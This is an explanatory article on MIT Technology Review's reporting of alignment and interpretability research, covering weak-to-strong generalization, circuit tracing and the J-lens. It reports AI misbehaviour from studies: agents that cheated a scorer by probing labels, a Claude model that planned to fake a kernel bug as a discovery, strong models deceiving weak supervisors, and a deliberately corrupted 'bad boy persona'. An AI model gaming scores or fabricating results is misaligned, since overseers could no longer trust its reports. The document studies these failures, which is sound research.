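# MIT Technology Review's coverage of technical alignment and interpretability research

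## The magazine's articles and the ideas they rely on

MIT Technology Review is a technology magazine founded in 1899 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which owns it. Since 2023 it has reported on two connected lines of AI research. Alignment is the effort to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts and their connections. Most of the articles report work by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Goodfire, a startup that builds tools for understanding and controlling models.

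The magazine says it publishes in six languages for millions of readers, including business leaders and "early adopters". Few of them are likely to read the original papers, so most see the research only through the magazine's articles. The magazine also says its coverage is independent of any influence, including MIT's ownership. That ownership matters little here because the studies in question come from companies, not MIT. Pressure is more likely to come from the magazine's "unequaled access to leading innovators and researchers", which it lists among its strengths, because companies grant that access and choose when to do so.

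Will Douglas Heaven, a senior editor with a PhD in computer science, wrote most of the articles. James O'Donnell, who writes for the magazine's AI newsletter, *The Algorithm*, interviewed him there in July 2026 about how to describe such research. Heaven said he disliked brain-like terms for language models because they suggest more human-like abilities than the models have, but conceded that nobody has a good alternative. The magazine's headlines use less restrained language, including "aliens", "bizarre inner workings" and an AI's "mind".

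The magazine's coverage starts with *Now we know what OpenAI's superalignment team has been up to* (2023). "Superalignment" is OpenAI's name for aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. The table lists that article and the main ones that followed.

| Date | Author | Article | Research covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Will Douglas Heaven | "Now we know what OpenAI's superalignment team has been up to" | OpenAI's experiment in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one |
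| November 2024 | Scott J Mulligan | "Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's 'mind'" | Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for examining Google's Gemma 2 models |
| 27 March 2025 | Will Douglas Heaven | "Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model" | Circuit tracing, a method for following a model's steps from prompt to answer |
| 18 June 2025 | Peter Hall | "OpenAI can rehabilitate AI models that develop a 'bad boy persona'" | How bad training data in one subject spoils a model's behaviour in others, and how to reverse it |
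| November 2025 | Will Douglas Heaven | "OpenAI's new LLM exposes the secrets of how AI really works" | A small experimental model with few internal connections, built to be easier to read |
| 12 January 2026 | Will Douglas Heaven | "Mechanistic interpretability: 10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026" | The field as a whole |
| 12 January 2026 | Will Douglas Heaven | "Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens" | The field as a whole, at feature length |
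| July 2026 | Will Douglas Heaven | News report on the Jacobian lens | Anthropic's tool for reading words a model is disposed to say soon |
| July 2026 | James O'Donnell | Interview with Heaven in *The Algorithm* | The same tool, and how seriously to take it |
| 19 October 2026 | — | "'We were looking at it wrong': The explosive claim that's upended the AI world" | Nick Cammarata's argument that neural networks are easier to understand than researchers thought |

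*Media Monitor* (2026), a feed of news summaries, covered the October 2026 article on the day it appeared, without giving its byline.

### What is inside a large language model

Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next. The software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network uses those lists to calculate a probability for every token that could follow. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives most of the probability to "Paris". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

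The calculation consists largely of very many small sums. The unit that performs one of them is a neuron. It takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

One common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, 2 and 3, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 4. The total is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, so the neuron's output, or activation, is 2. If the second input rises to 10, the total falls to −5 and the neuron outputs zero.

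The weights and constants are the model's parameters. Once training ends, they stay the same for every user and question, while activations change with each token. Interpretability researchers study both because the parameters determine what a model can do, and the activations show which parts of it the model uses on a given prompt.

Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one below. In the July 2026 news report, Heaven compared an LLM to a stack of books, with each book as a layer. The books at the bottom process the incoming text, those at the top prepare the output, and those in the middle do most of the difficult work. The comparison is fair for a general reader, but it leaves out attention, the other main component of a modern language model. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Without it, a model processing the last word of a question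 would have no access to the first word.

The parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A training program runs the model on a passage of real text, checks the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token, and calculates a penalty, usually −ln p. The penalty is about 2.3 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 if it gave 0.5. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In a second stage, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

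### Why trained models are hard to read

In the January 2026 feature on "biologists", Heaven writes that the parameters of a 200-billion-parameter model, which he calls medium-sized, would cover San Francisco if printed on paper. The city has an area of roughly 120 square kilometres, so each number would get about six square centimetres, the size of a large postage stamp.

The image conveys the quantity well, but interpreting the numbers is a deeper difficulty, since a person could read the number on any sheet without learning anything. A model's developers have every parameter on file and can record every activation, but they lack an explanation of what the numbers do. In ordinary software, a programmer chose each step for a reason and often left a comment explaining it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that a model works out its own strategies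 during training, that these are spread across the billions of computations behind every word, and that they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

An obvious way to start studying a neural network is to record what activates one neuron and name the neuron accordingly. Early researchers tried this on image-recognition models and found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recounts the best-known example, a neuron that was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network without enough neurons for all its concepts represents unrelated ones with the same neurons, grouped only because they rarely interfere with each other. If that is right, a neuron's mix of responses reveals almost nothing about how the network works, and researchers have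 to separate the concepts before they can study the network. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, now argues that the field misread this evidence, and the October 2026 article is based on that claim.

### What alignment research tries to fix

Predicting text well is a different goal from being useful or honest. The text that models learn from contains both good and bad advice, and a good predictor has to be able to produce either. The second stage of training pushes a model toward the answers its developers want, but they can only rate the answers they see. They have to infer how the model will behave on other questions.

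The research behind Hall's June 2025 article shows how badly that inference can fail. OpenAI trained a reasoning model, which writes working notes before it answers, to give incorrect responses in one narrow subject. Its behaviour also deteriorated in subjects unrelated to the training, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect was stronger in versions of the model that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. In its notes, the original model sometimes referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained model occasionally took on a different character, which the researchers called a "bad boy persona". The magazine used that phrase in its headline.

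The same project included interpretability research. According to the OECD's summary, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), the researchers found internal features linked to the toxic outputs and developed ways to detect, control and reverse the behaviour. The OECD also notes that no actual harm had occurred. Researchers had deliberately corrupted the models to study the effects.

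Superalignment extends the problem to systems much more capable than their supervisors. Rating answers works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but such a system could produce work that its supervisors can't check. OpenAI's 2023 experiment used two existing models as stand-ins for the human supervisor and the more capable system.

### What mechanistic interpretability looks for

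Developers can test a model by asking it questions and grading the answers, but these tests cover only the questions someone thought to ask. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope that explaining how a model arrives at its answers would help them predict its behavior in untested cases, and might reveal when a model gives acceptable answers for unacceptable reasons.

Much of the work starts with features. A feature is an internal pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and it may extend over many neurons. To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes the list of activations x at one point in the model and rewrites it as a weighted sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

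x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each c measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes nearly all the c's to zero, so only a few patterns remain for any one token. Researchers then collect passages in which a pattern is strong and look for what those passages have in common. If the passages are all about bridges, they label the pattern "bridges". As a stricter test of the label, researchers turn the pattern up or down and check whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the label.

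Google DeepMind (2024) likened these autoencoders to a microscope when it announced Gemma Scope, a free set of hundreds of them for its Gemma 2 models, on 31 July 2024. The comparison is slightly generous, because a microscope shows the specimen itself, while a sparse autoencoder produces an approximation of it (hence the ≈ in the formula). The labels are also a person's or another model's interpretation of the examples.

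Features explain what a model represents at a given point. To explain how it gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers look for circuits, which are chains of features that act on one another. The clearest small example comes from the work behind Heaven's November 2025 article. OpenAI's researchers trained models in which they forced most of the weights to zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections. One task concerned the programming language Python, where a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* sets out the mechanism the researchers found in four steps:

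1. The model records single and double quotation marks in separate internal channels.
2. A layer of neurons converts these into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type.
3. Attention skips the text in between, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position.
4. The model predicts a closing mark of the same type.

The researchers tested this account by deleting parts of the model. The small circuit still did the task when they removed everything else, and the model failed when they deleted only the circuit's few connections, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task. Few explanations in the field are this complete. For more complicated behaviour in the same models, such as tracking what a variable in a program refers to, OpenAI had only partial explanations, although these still helped to predict what the model would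 do. The models were also far smaller than the ones the company sells.

### Questions for judging the articles

In its *Editorial guidelines*, MIT Technology Review asks its journalists for accurate, fair and independent coverage. It also asks them to make serious efforts to ensure that assertions about organisations are true, including assertions the magazine repeats from others. This standard applies to articles about a company's research.

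In the quotation-mark study, the researchers measured whether a small model could still do one task after they had cut parts of it away. A writer can fairly report that OpenAI explained how this model closes a quotation. The magazine claimed much more in its headline, which says the new model "exposes the secrets of how AI really works". Editors commonly write headlines to attract readers, so the text of an article is the better test of whether the writer reported the research correctly, but many people see only the headline.

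Does the writer give the limits of the result? Researchers often state these themselves. In its account of the persona work, for example, OpenAI recommends reading a model's notes to understand its behaviour, but warns that this may stop working in future models. A writer can report such a caveat in one sentence. Other limits are harder to find, such as how small a model was, how the researchers picked their examples, or how often a method fails.

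It matters whether an article quotes people with no stake in the result, because a company that sells a model gains from the impression that it can see inside the model. Heaven made a similar point about Anthropic in the July 2026 interview, describing a narrative in which the company has built a mysterious technology and is also the one to figure it out. But disinterested commentators are scarce. A scientist at a rival company had no part in the study but may still want the field to look promising, and many of the people best able to judge the work have jobs at such companies.

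Heaven's circuit-tracing article and Hall's persona article both came out on the day the companies published the research, so any outside expert had to form a view before other scientists had discussed the work in public. But the October 2026 article came out after debate had begun, and according to *Media Monitor*, it quoted sceptics from Stanford University, the Alignment Research Center and Google DeepMind.

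## A training experiment: OpenAI's weak-to-strong generalization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on people's ratings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives an example of where this could fail. If a future model wrote a million lines of complicated code, human reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code was safe to run or whether the model was answering questions about it honestly.

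The paper was the first from OpenAI's superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike set up in July 2023. The magazine interviewed Sutskever that autumn, before the team had published anything. According to Fortune (2023), he said his new focus was on preventing an artificial superintelligence from going rogue. He called AI's future "monumental, earth-shattering" in the extract in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*. Heaven was more restrained in his December article on the team's results. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's In-House Initiative Explores Stopping an AI From Going Rogue*, he called the work a "low-key research paper" and said it did not mark a big breakthrough.

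### How the experiment works

In 2023 nobody could test the problem directly, because no model was broadly smarter than the people supervising it. The team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. For each task, the researchers followed three steps:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then recorded its predictions on new examples. These predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
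2. They trained the large model, called the student, on the weak labels.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

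A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if every label had been correct. All the models in the main experiments came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

There is good reason to expect a PGR of zero, because training pushes the student to reproduce the weak labels, and a student that reproduced them perfectly would copy every mistake. The team hoped the large model could do better by drawing on what it had already learned from text. For example, a model trained on thousands of online reviews has probably learned to distinguish praise from complaint. The labels then only have to indicate which distinction the researchers want, so some wrong labels may do little harm.

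### Results by task

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of models, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models |
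| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some pairs close in size | Training a chain of intermediate models raised PGR, especially for larger students |
| ChatGPT preference data | Roughly 10% | Extra training on the text of the conversations added about 10 to 20 percentage points |

The language tasks covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and the team turned all of them into two-way choices. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the weak label. The confidence term, which is added to that penalty, favours a firm prediction even if the label contradicts it. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor's label is "no", the ordinary penalty pushes the 0.9 down and the confidence term pushes it up, so the student's original answer may survive. The confidence term helped most when the student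 was far larger than its supervisor. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

In the chess puzzles, the student had to find the best first move. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the reverse of the pattern in the language tasks. The team therefore tried training in smaller steps, with a small model labelling examples for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled examples for the next. In early tests, the same method barely helped with the language tasks and did not help with the preference data.

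The preference data, which record the answers people preferred in conversations with ChatGPT, are the closest of the three to real alignment work. Developers use such data to train the reward model that scores a chatbot's answers during RLHF. PGR on this task almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would "likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work".

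### "20% to 70% better"

Heaven called the results "mixed", which is a fair summary. He quoted Pavel Izmailov, one of the researchers, who was pleased that GPT-4 had outperformed its teacher at all but said it fell far short of what it could do by itself. Heaven compared the setup to a third grader teaching a 12th grader, which closely follows an example in the paper.

The article's main number is harder to defend. Heaven wrote that on the language tasks GPT-4 did "20% to 70% better than GPT-2", its supervisor. Burns and colleagues report their results mainly as PGR, and 20% to 70% is a plausible range for PGR on these tasks. Most likely, Heaven or someone who briefed him mistook the share of the performance gap recovered for an improvement over the supervisor.

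PGR and percentage improvement over the supervisor can differ widely. Suppose a supervisor scores 60 out of 100 and the ceiling is 90, a gap of 30 points. A PGR of 20% puts the student at 66, which is 10% better than the supervisor. A PGR of 70% puts it at 81, which is 35% better; a score 70% better than the supervisor's would be 102, above the maximum of 100.

The design of the language tasks supports this explanation. Each was a choice between two answers that were correct about equally often, so guessing would score around 50%. For even a perfect student to be 70% better than its supervisor, the supervisor would have to score below 59%, hardly better than guessing. The explanation also fits the sentence before the figure in Heaven's article, where he wrote that the team measured the gap between GPT-4 trained on GPT-2's guesses and GPT-4 trained on correct answers. That gap is how far the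 student fell short of the ceiling, so Heaven was evidently working from some description of the ceiling comparison.

The misreading makes the method look more successful than it was. It spread to Slashdot and to BGR's *OpenAI's Plan To Prevent Superintelligent AI From Going Rogue Might Actually Work*, which both quoted the sentence.

The supervisor was not GPT-2 either, but a small model of roughly similar ability, built like GPT-4 and trained on the same text. Burns and colleagues call it "GPT-2-level" and explain in a footnote that their series of models excludes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), also uses "GPT-2-level". Shortening this to "GPT-2" does little harm for most readers, but it affects one of the criticisms in the article.

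Heaven's paragraph of results covers the language tasks and the chess puzzles but not the preference data, which matters most for judging whether the method could replace human raters. OpenAI said in its announcement that the confidence method "still doesn't work" on that data. The announcement also gives a more intuitive measure of success than PGR. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained with this method by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

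### Thilo Hagendorff's objections

The article includes comments from Thilo Hagendorff, an alignment researcher at the University of Stuttgart with no evident stake in the result. He applauded OpenAI for moving from speculation to experiment but raised two objections.

Hagendorff thought GPT-2 might be too poor a teacher, because it tends to produce nonsense on anything complex, and he wanted to know what would happen with GPT-3. The paper contains much of the answer. Burns and colleagues tested supervisors of many sizes, and students recovered more of the gap when the supervisor was larger, on both the language tasks and the chess puzzles. On the language tasks, the supervisor also had an easier job than his criticism implies, because the team had trained it on correct answers to each task and it only had to choose between two labels.

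The researchers raise a related but more serious worry, that a small model's mistakes may be unlike a human's. They found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, apparently because one model has difficulty learning another's mistakes. But a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the errors. To imitate that situation, the team added the supervisor's answer to the text of every question, so that the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term, so the headline results depend on copying being difficult.

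The researchers also note that their experiment differs from the real problem because GPT-4's training text probably included discussions of questions much like those in the tests, whereas nobody has written down superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. To test whether this mattered, they used an older image classifier to supervise image models that had never seen a classification label. The student models still recovered about half the gap, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen similar answers.

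Hagendorff also objected, correctly, that the experiment does not address a superintelligence that hides its true behaviour and only pretends to be aligned. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues list the assumptions behind their wider plan. One is that a model will have no long-term goals immediately after its initial training, and so no reason to deceive anyone. They add that the assumptions may not be valid.

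*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) studied this question with the same kind of setup. The concern is that a strong model could deceive its weak supervisor by behaving well on matters the supervisor understands and badly on those it doesn't. In experiments on preference data, training the strong model only on correct labels that the supervisor was confident about did not reduce this deception. Using intermediate models between the two reduced it somewhat.

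Heaven also warned readers that the project's premise was disputed. In the passages that Slashdot quotes, he wrote that many researchers still questioned whether machines would ever match human intelligence, while OpenAI's team took their eventual superiority "as given". The caveat was accurate in 2023 but has since become dated. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes leading models as increasingly superhuman in various domains.

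### The end of the superalignment team

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Alongside the paper, it announced $10 million in grants in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. MIT Technology Review reported that university labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for up to $2 million, and graduate students for one-year fellowships of $150,000.

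The company disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote that he had long been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity. Their account concerns OpenAI's commitment to the research and doesn't affect whether the 2023 results were sound.

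### Weak-to-strong research in 2025 and 2026

Other groups kept working on the problem, helped by code that OpenAI released with the paper. The reference list of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) includes studies of image models, reasoning and trustworthiness, and a study that combines weak supervision with debate.

Theorists have explained part of the effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* reviews one result showing that a student can outperform its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. It also reviews others that link the size of the gain to how much the two models' predictions differ. These findings are consistent with the 2023 test in which nearly all the benefit disappeared when the student could easily copy its supervisor. Much of this theory covers only linear models, which are far simpler than a language model.

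Recent methods use weak labels more selectively. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), researchers trained a model to predict whether the student already knew an answer, so they could leave out weak labels likely to do harm. This outperformed methods that always use the labels, but the researchers judged existing approaches "still far from recovering the full capabilities of strong models". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) presents a method for questions that differ from those in training. It combines several weak supervisors and learns to give the more reliable ones more weight.

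The biggest reported gain came from AI agents. The 2023 paper proposed using weak-to-strong methods to align a model that could then do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had existing models do the weak-to-strong research itself. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both papers.

The study used two small open models from the Qwen family as supervisor and student. The task was to predict which chat answers people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's team had got its worst results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their simple methods, which reached 0.68, trained the student first on the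 half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, and then more gently on all of them.

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and adjust their methods to the score. Some cheated by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the correct label, or by running code that they were supposed to have the supervisor and student judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, explains that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. In tests on new data, which are better evidence, the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on coding.

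A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether the top method would work at that scale. The discrepancy also shows that a company's summary of its own research can contain errors too.

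By August 2026, agents were working on a broader set of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and could outperform ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

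In all this work, researchers could score the agents' results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much alignment research has no such clear test and that human judgement of it is often systematically flawed. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers would tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. A developer could then release a misaligned system because of a convincing but wrong safety assessment, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

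## Looking inside a model: circuit tracing and the J-lens

Heaven's articles of March 2025 and July 2026 cover circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, two of Anthropic's methods for studying what happens inside a model before it answers. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, judged models only by their answers.

### Features and the Golden Gate Bridge

Circuit tracing grew out of dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. In 2024 Anthropic applied dictionary learning to Claude Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and found how the model represented millions of concepts.

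One feature was active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers raised its activation far above the normal range, Claude brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and even claimed to be the bridge. This confirmed that the feature represented the bridge, but dictionary learning alone could not link such features into circuits.

In the March 2025 article, Heaven calls features "components". The word is easy for a general reader to understand, but it wrongly suggests that a feature is a separate part of the model.

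### How circuit tracing works

Anthropic published two papers on the method on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models.

The researchers start by building a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder only describes the activations at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates the calculation that the neurons perform. At each layer it reads the same input as the neurons and works out which of its own features are active. It then predicts the neurons' output at layer L from the active features at that layer and all earlier ones:

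ŷ(L) = W(1→L)·a(1) + W(2→L)·a(2) + … + W(L→L)·a(L)

Here a(1) is the list of feature activations at layer 1, W(1→L) are the learned weights that turn those activations into a contribution to layer L, and ŷ(L) is the prediction. Training penalises the transcoder for wrong predictions and for using many features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The predictions are never perfect, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction that makes up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns without trying to explain them. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

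effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

These effects add up. If two features have activations of 4 and 2, and their weights to a third feature are 0.5 and −0.5, they contribute 2 and −1, which gives the third feature an input of 1. Researchers can therefore start with the word the model produced, find the features that contributed most to it, then find what contributed to those, and continue back to the prompt. Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections. A pruning program typically cuts the number of features tenfold but loses about 20% of the explanation, and the researchers group the remaining features by hand.

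In a simple case, Claude completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce the answer. A weaker path also led directly from Dallas to Austin. Since a trace describes the substitute model, the researchers have to test it on the real one. When they suppressed the Texas features in Claude and switched on features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

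### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, and the trace showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum. Its features represented adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path dealt only with the last digits. It contained a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

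When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced the answer again in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through parameter adjustments that made correct answers more likely. This training doesn't require the explanation to match the calculation. The same could be true when a developer asks a model why it took some action, so a plausible reply is weak evidence of what happened inside the model.

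The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998. This suggests that Claude had learned a general piece of arithmetic, not just memorised the sum.

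### A rhyme chosen in advance

The researchers also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that this surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to choose its words one at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

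An active feature might have had no influence on the line, so the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features to see what changed. Claude then wrote a line that ended in "habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. The intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. This is strong evidence that the model can choose a rhyme first and write towards it, but not that it always does so, because the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined.

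### Shared concepts and false answers

Claude used many of the same features when the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt. The shared features were still more strongly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

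Another trace helps explain why chatbots make things up. In conversation, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Claude said that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, Claude named a sport for Batkin, apparently at random. Claude made a similar error without any intervention when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, and Claude credited him with a famous paper he did not write.

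### How complete were the March 2025 article's caveats?

Heaven gives four limits in the March article. The researchers could see only a few percent of what goes on in the model, tracing even a short prompt took hours, they had studied just ten tasks, and the method could not explain how the structures had formed during training. The papers support these points, though Lindsey and colleagues are slightly more optimistic about time. They write that the overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours when the method works, but further tests can take longer.

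Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples "undoubtedly a biased sample". A reader can reasonably accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in the way they describe, but ten successful examples can't show how much of the model's behaviour has an explanation this clear.

It is also unclear how closely the substitute matches the original. Ameisen and colleagues report that their best transcoder for a small 18-layer research model led to the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test was demanding because they excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. The figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The correction for each prompt removes the difference in output, but the substitute may still reach that output through different steps, which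 is why the interventions on the real model matter so much.

Because the attention patterns are copied, a trace also can't show why information moved from one word to another, only that it did. In the French version of the "opposite of small" example, an important step appeared to work by changing attention, so the trace missed it.

For safety work, the risk of missing something is more serious than the hours of labour. Lindsey and colleagues warn that there is "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the part of a calculation that matters for safety. Finding no dangerous reasoning in a model would therefore be only modest evidence that it is safe.

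Heaven also quotes two researchers from outside Anthropic, Jack Merullo and Eden Biran. That is a reasonable amount of outside comment for an article published on the same day as the research, and more than he included in July 2026.

### From the logit lens to the J-lens

Circuit tracing requires hours of work on each prompt and a transcoder that takes a lot of compute to train. The J-lens takes much less compute and work to use, and it outputs a ranked list of words.

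It extends an older tool, the logit lens. At the end of its calculation, a language model multiplies the activations in its last layer by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same table to the activations h from an earlier layer:

logit lens scores = W·h

This treats the earlier layer as if it represented words in the same way as the last one, which is roughly true near the end of the model and increasingly wrong further back. The J-lens adds a translation step, J:

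J-lens scores = W·J·h

(Both formulas leave out a rescaling step.) In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) calculated J by measuring how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the last layer, at the current token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. They averaged the results over a thousand samples of text because a measurement on a single prompt would partly reflect what the model happened to be doing there. The average captures what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later.

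On one question with the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but at earlier layers it produced fragments such as "vah". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens captures much of the same content, so the J-lens improves on a familiar tool, mainly in the earlier layers.

The researchers call the patterns that the lens picks out the J-space. About 25 are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, but they strongly influence some kinds of reasoning. When the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-lens although Claude neither read nor wrote the word. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such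 swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other abilities barely depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

### The invented bug

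Heaven's July 2026 article describes a striking example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Claude had to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, the program at its core. When it couldn't find one, it planned to add a bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens at the comma where Claude changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before Claude had written anything about deception. "Fake" then stayed prominent while Claude wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt.

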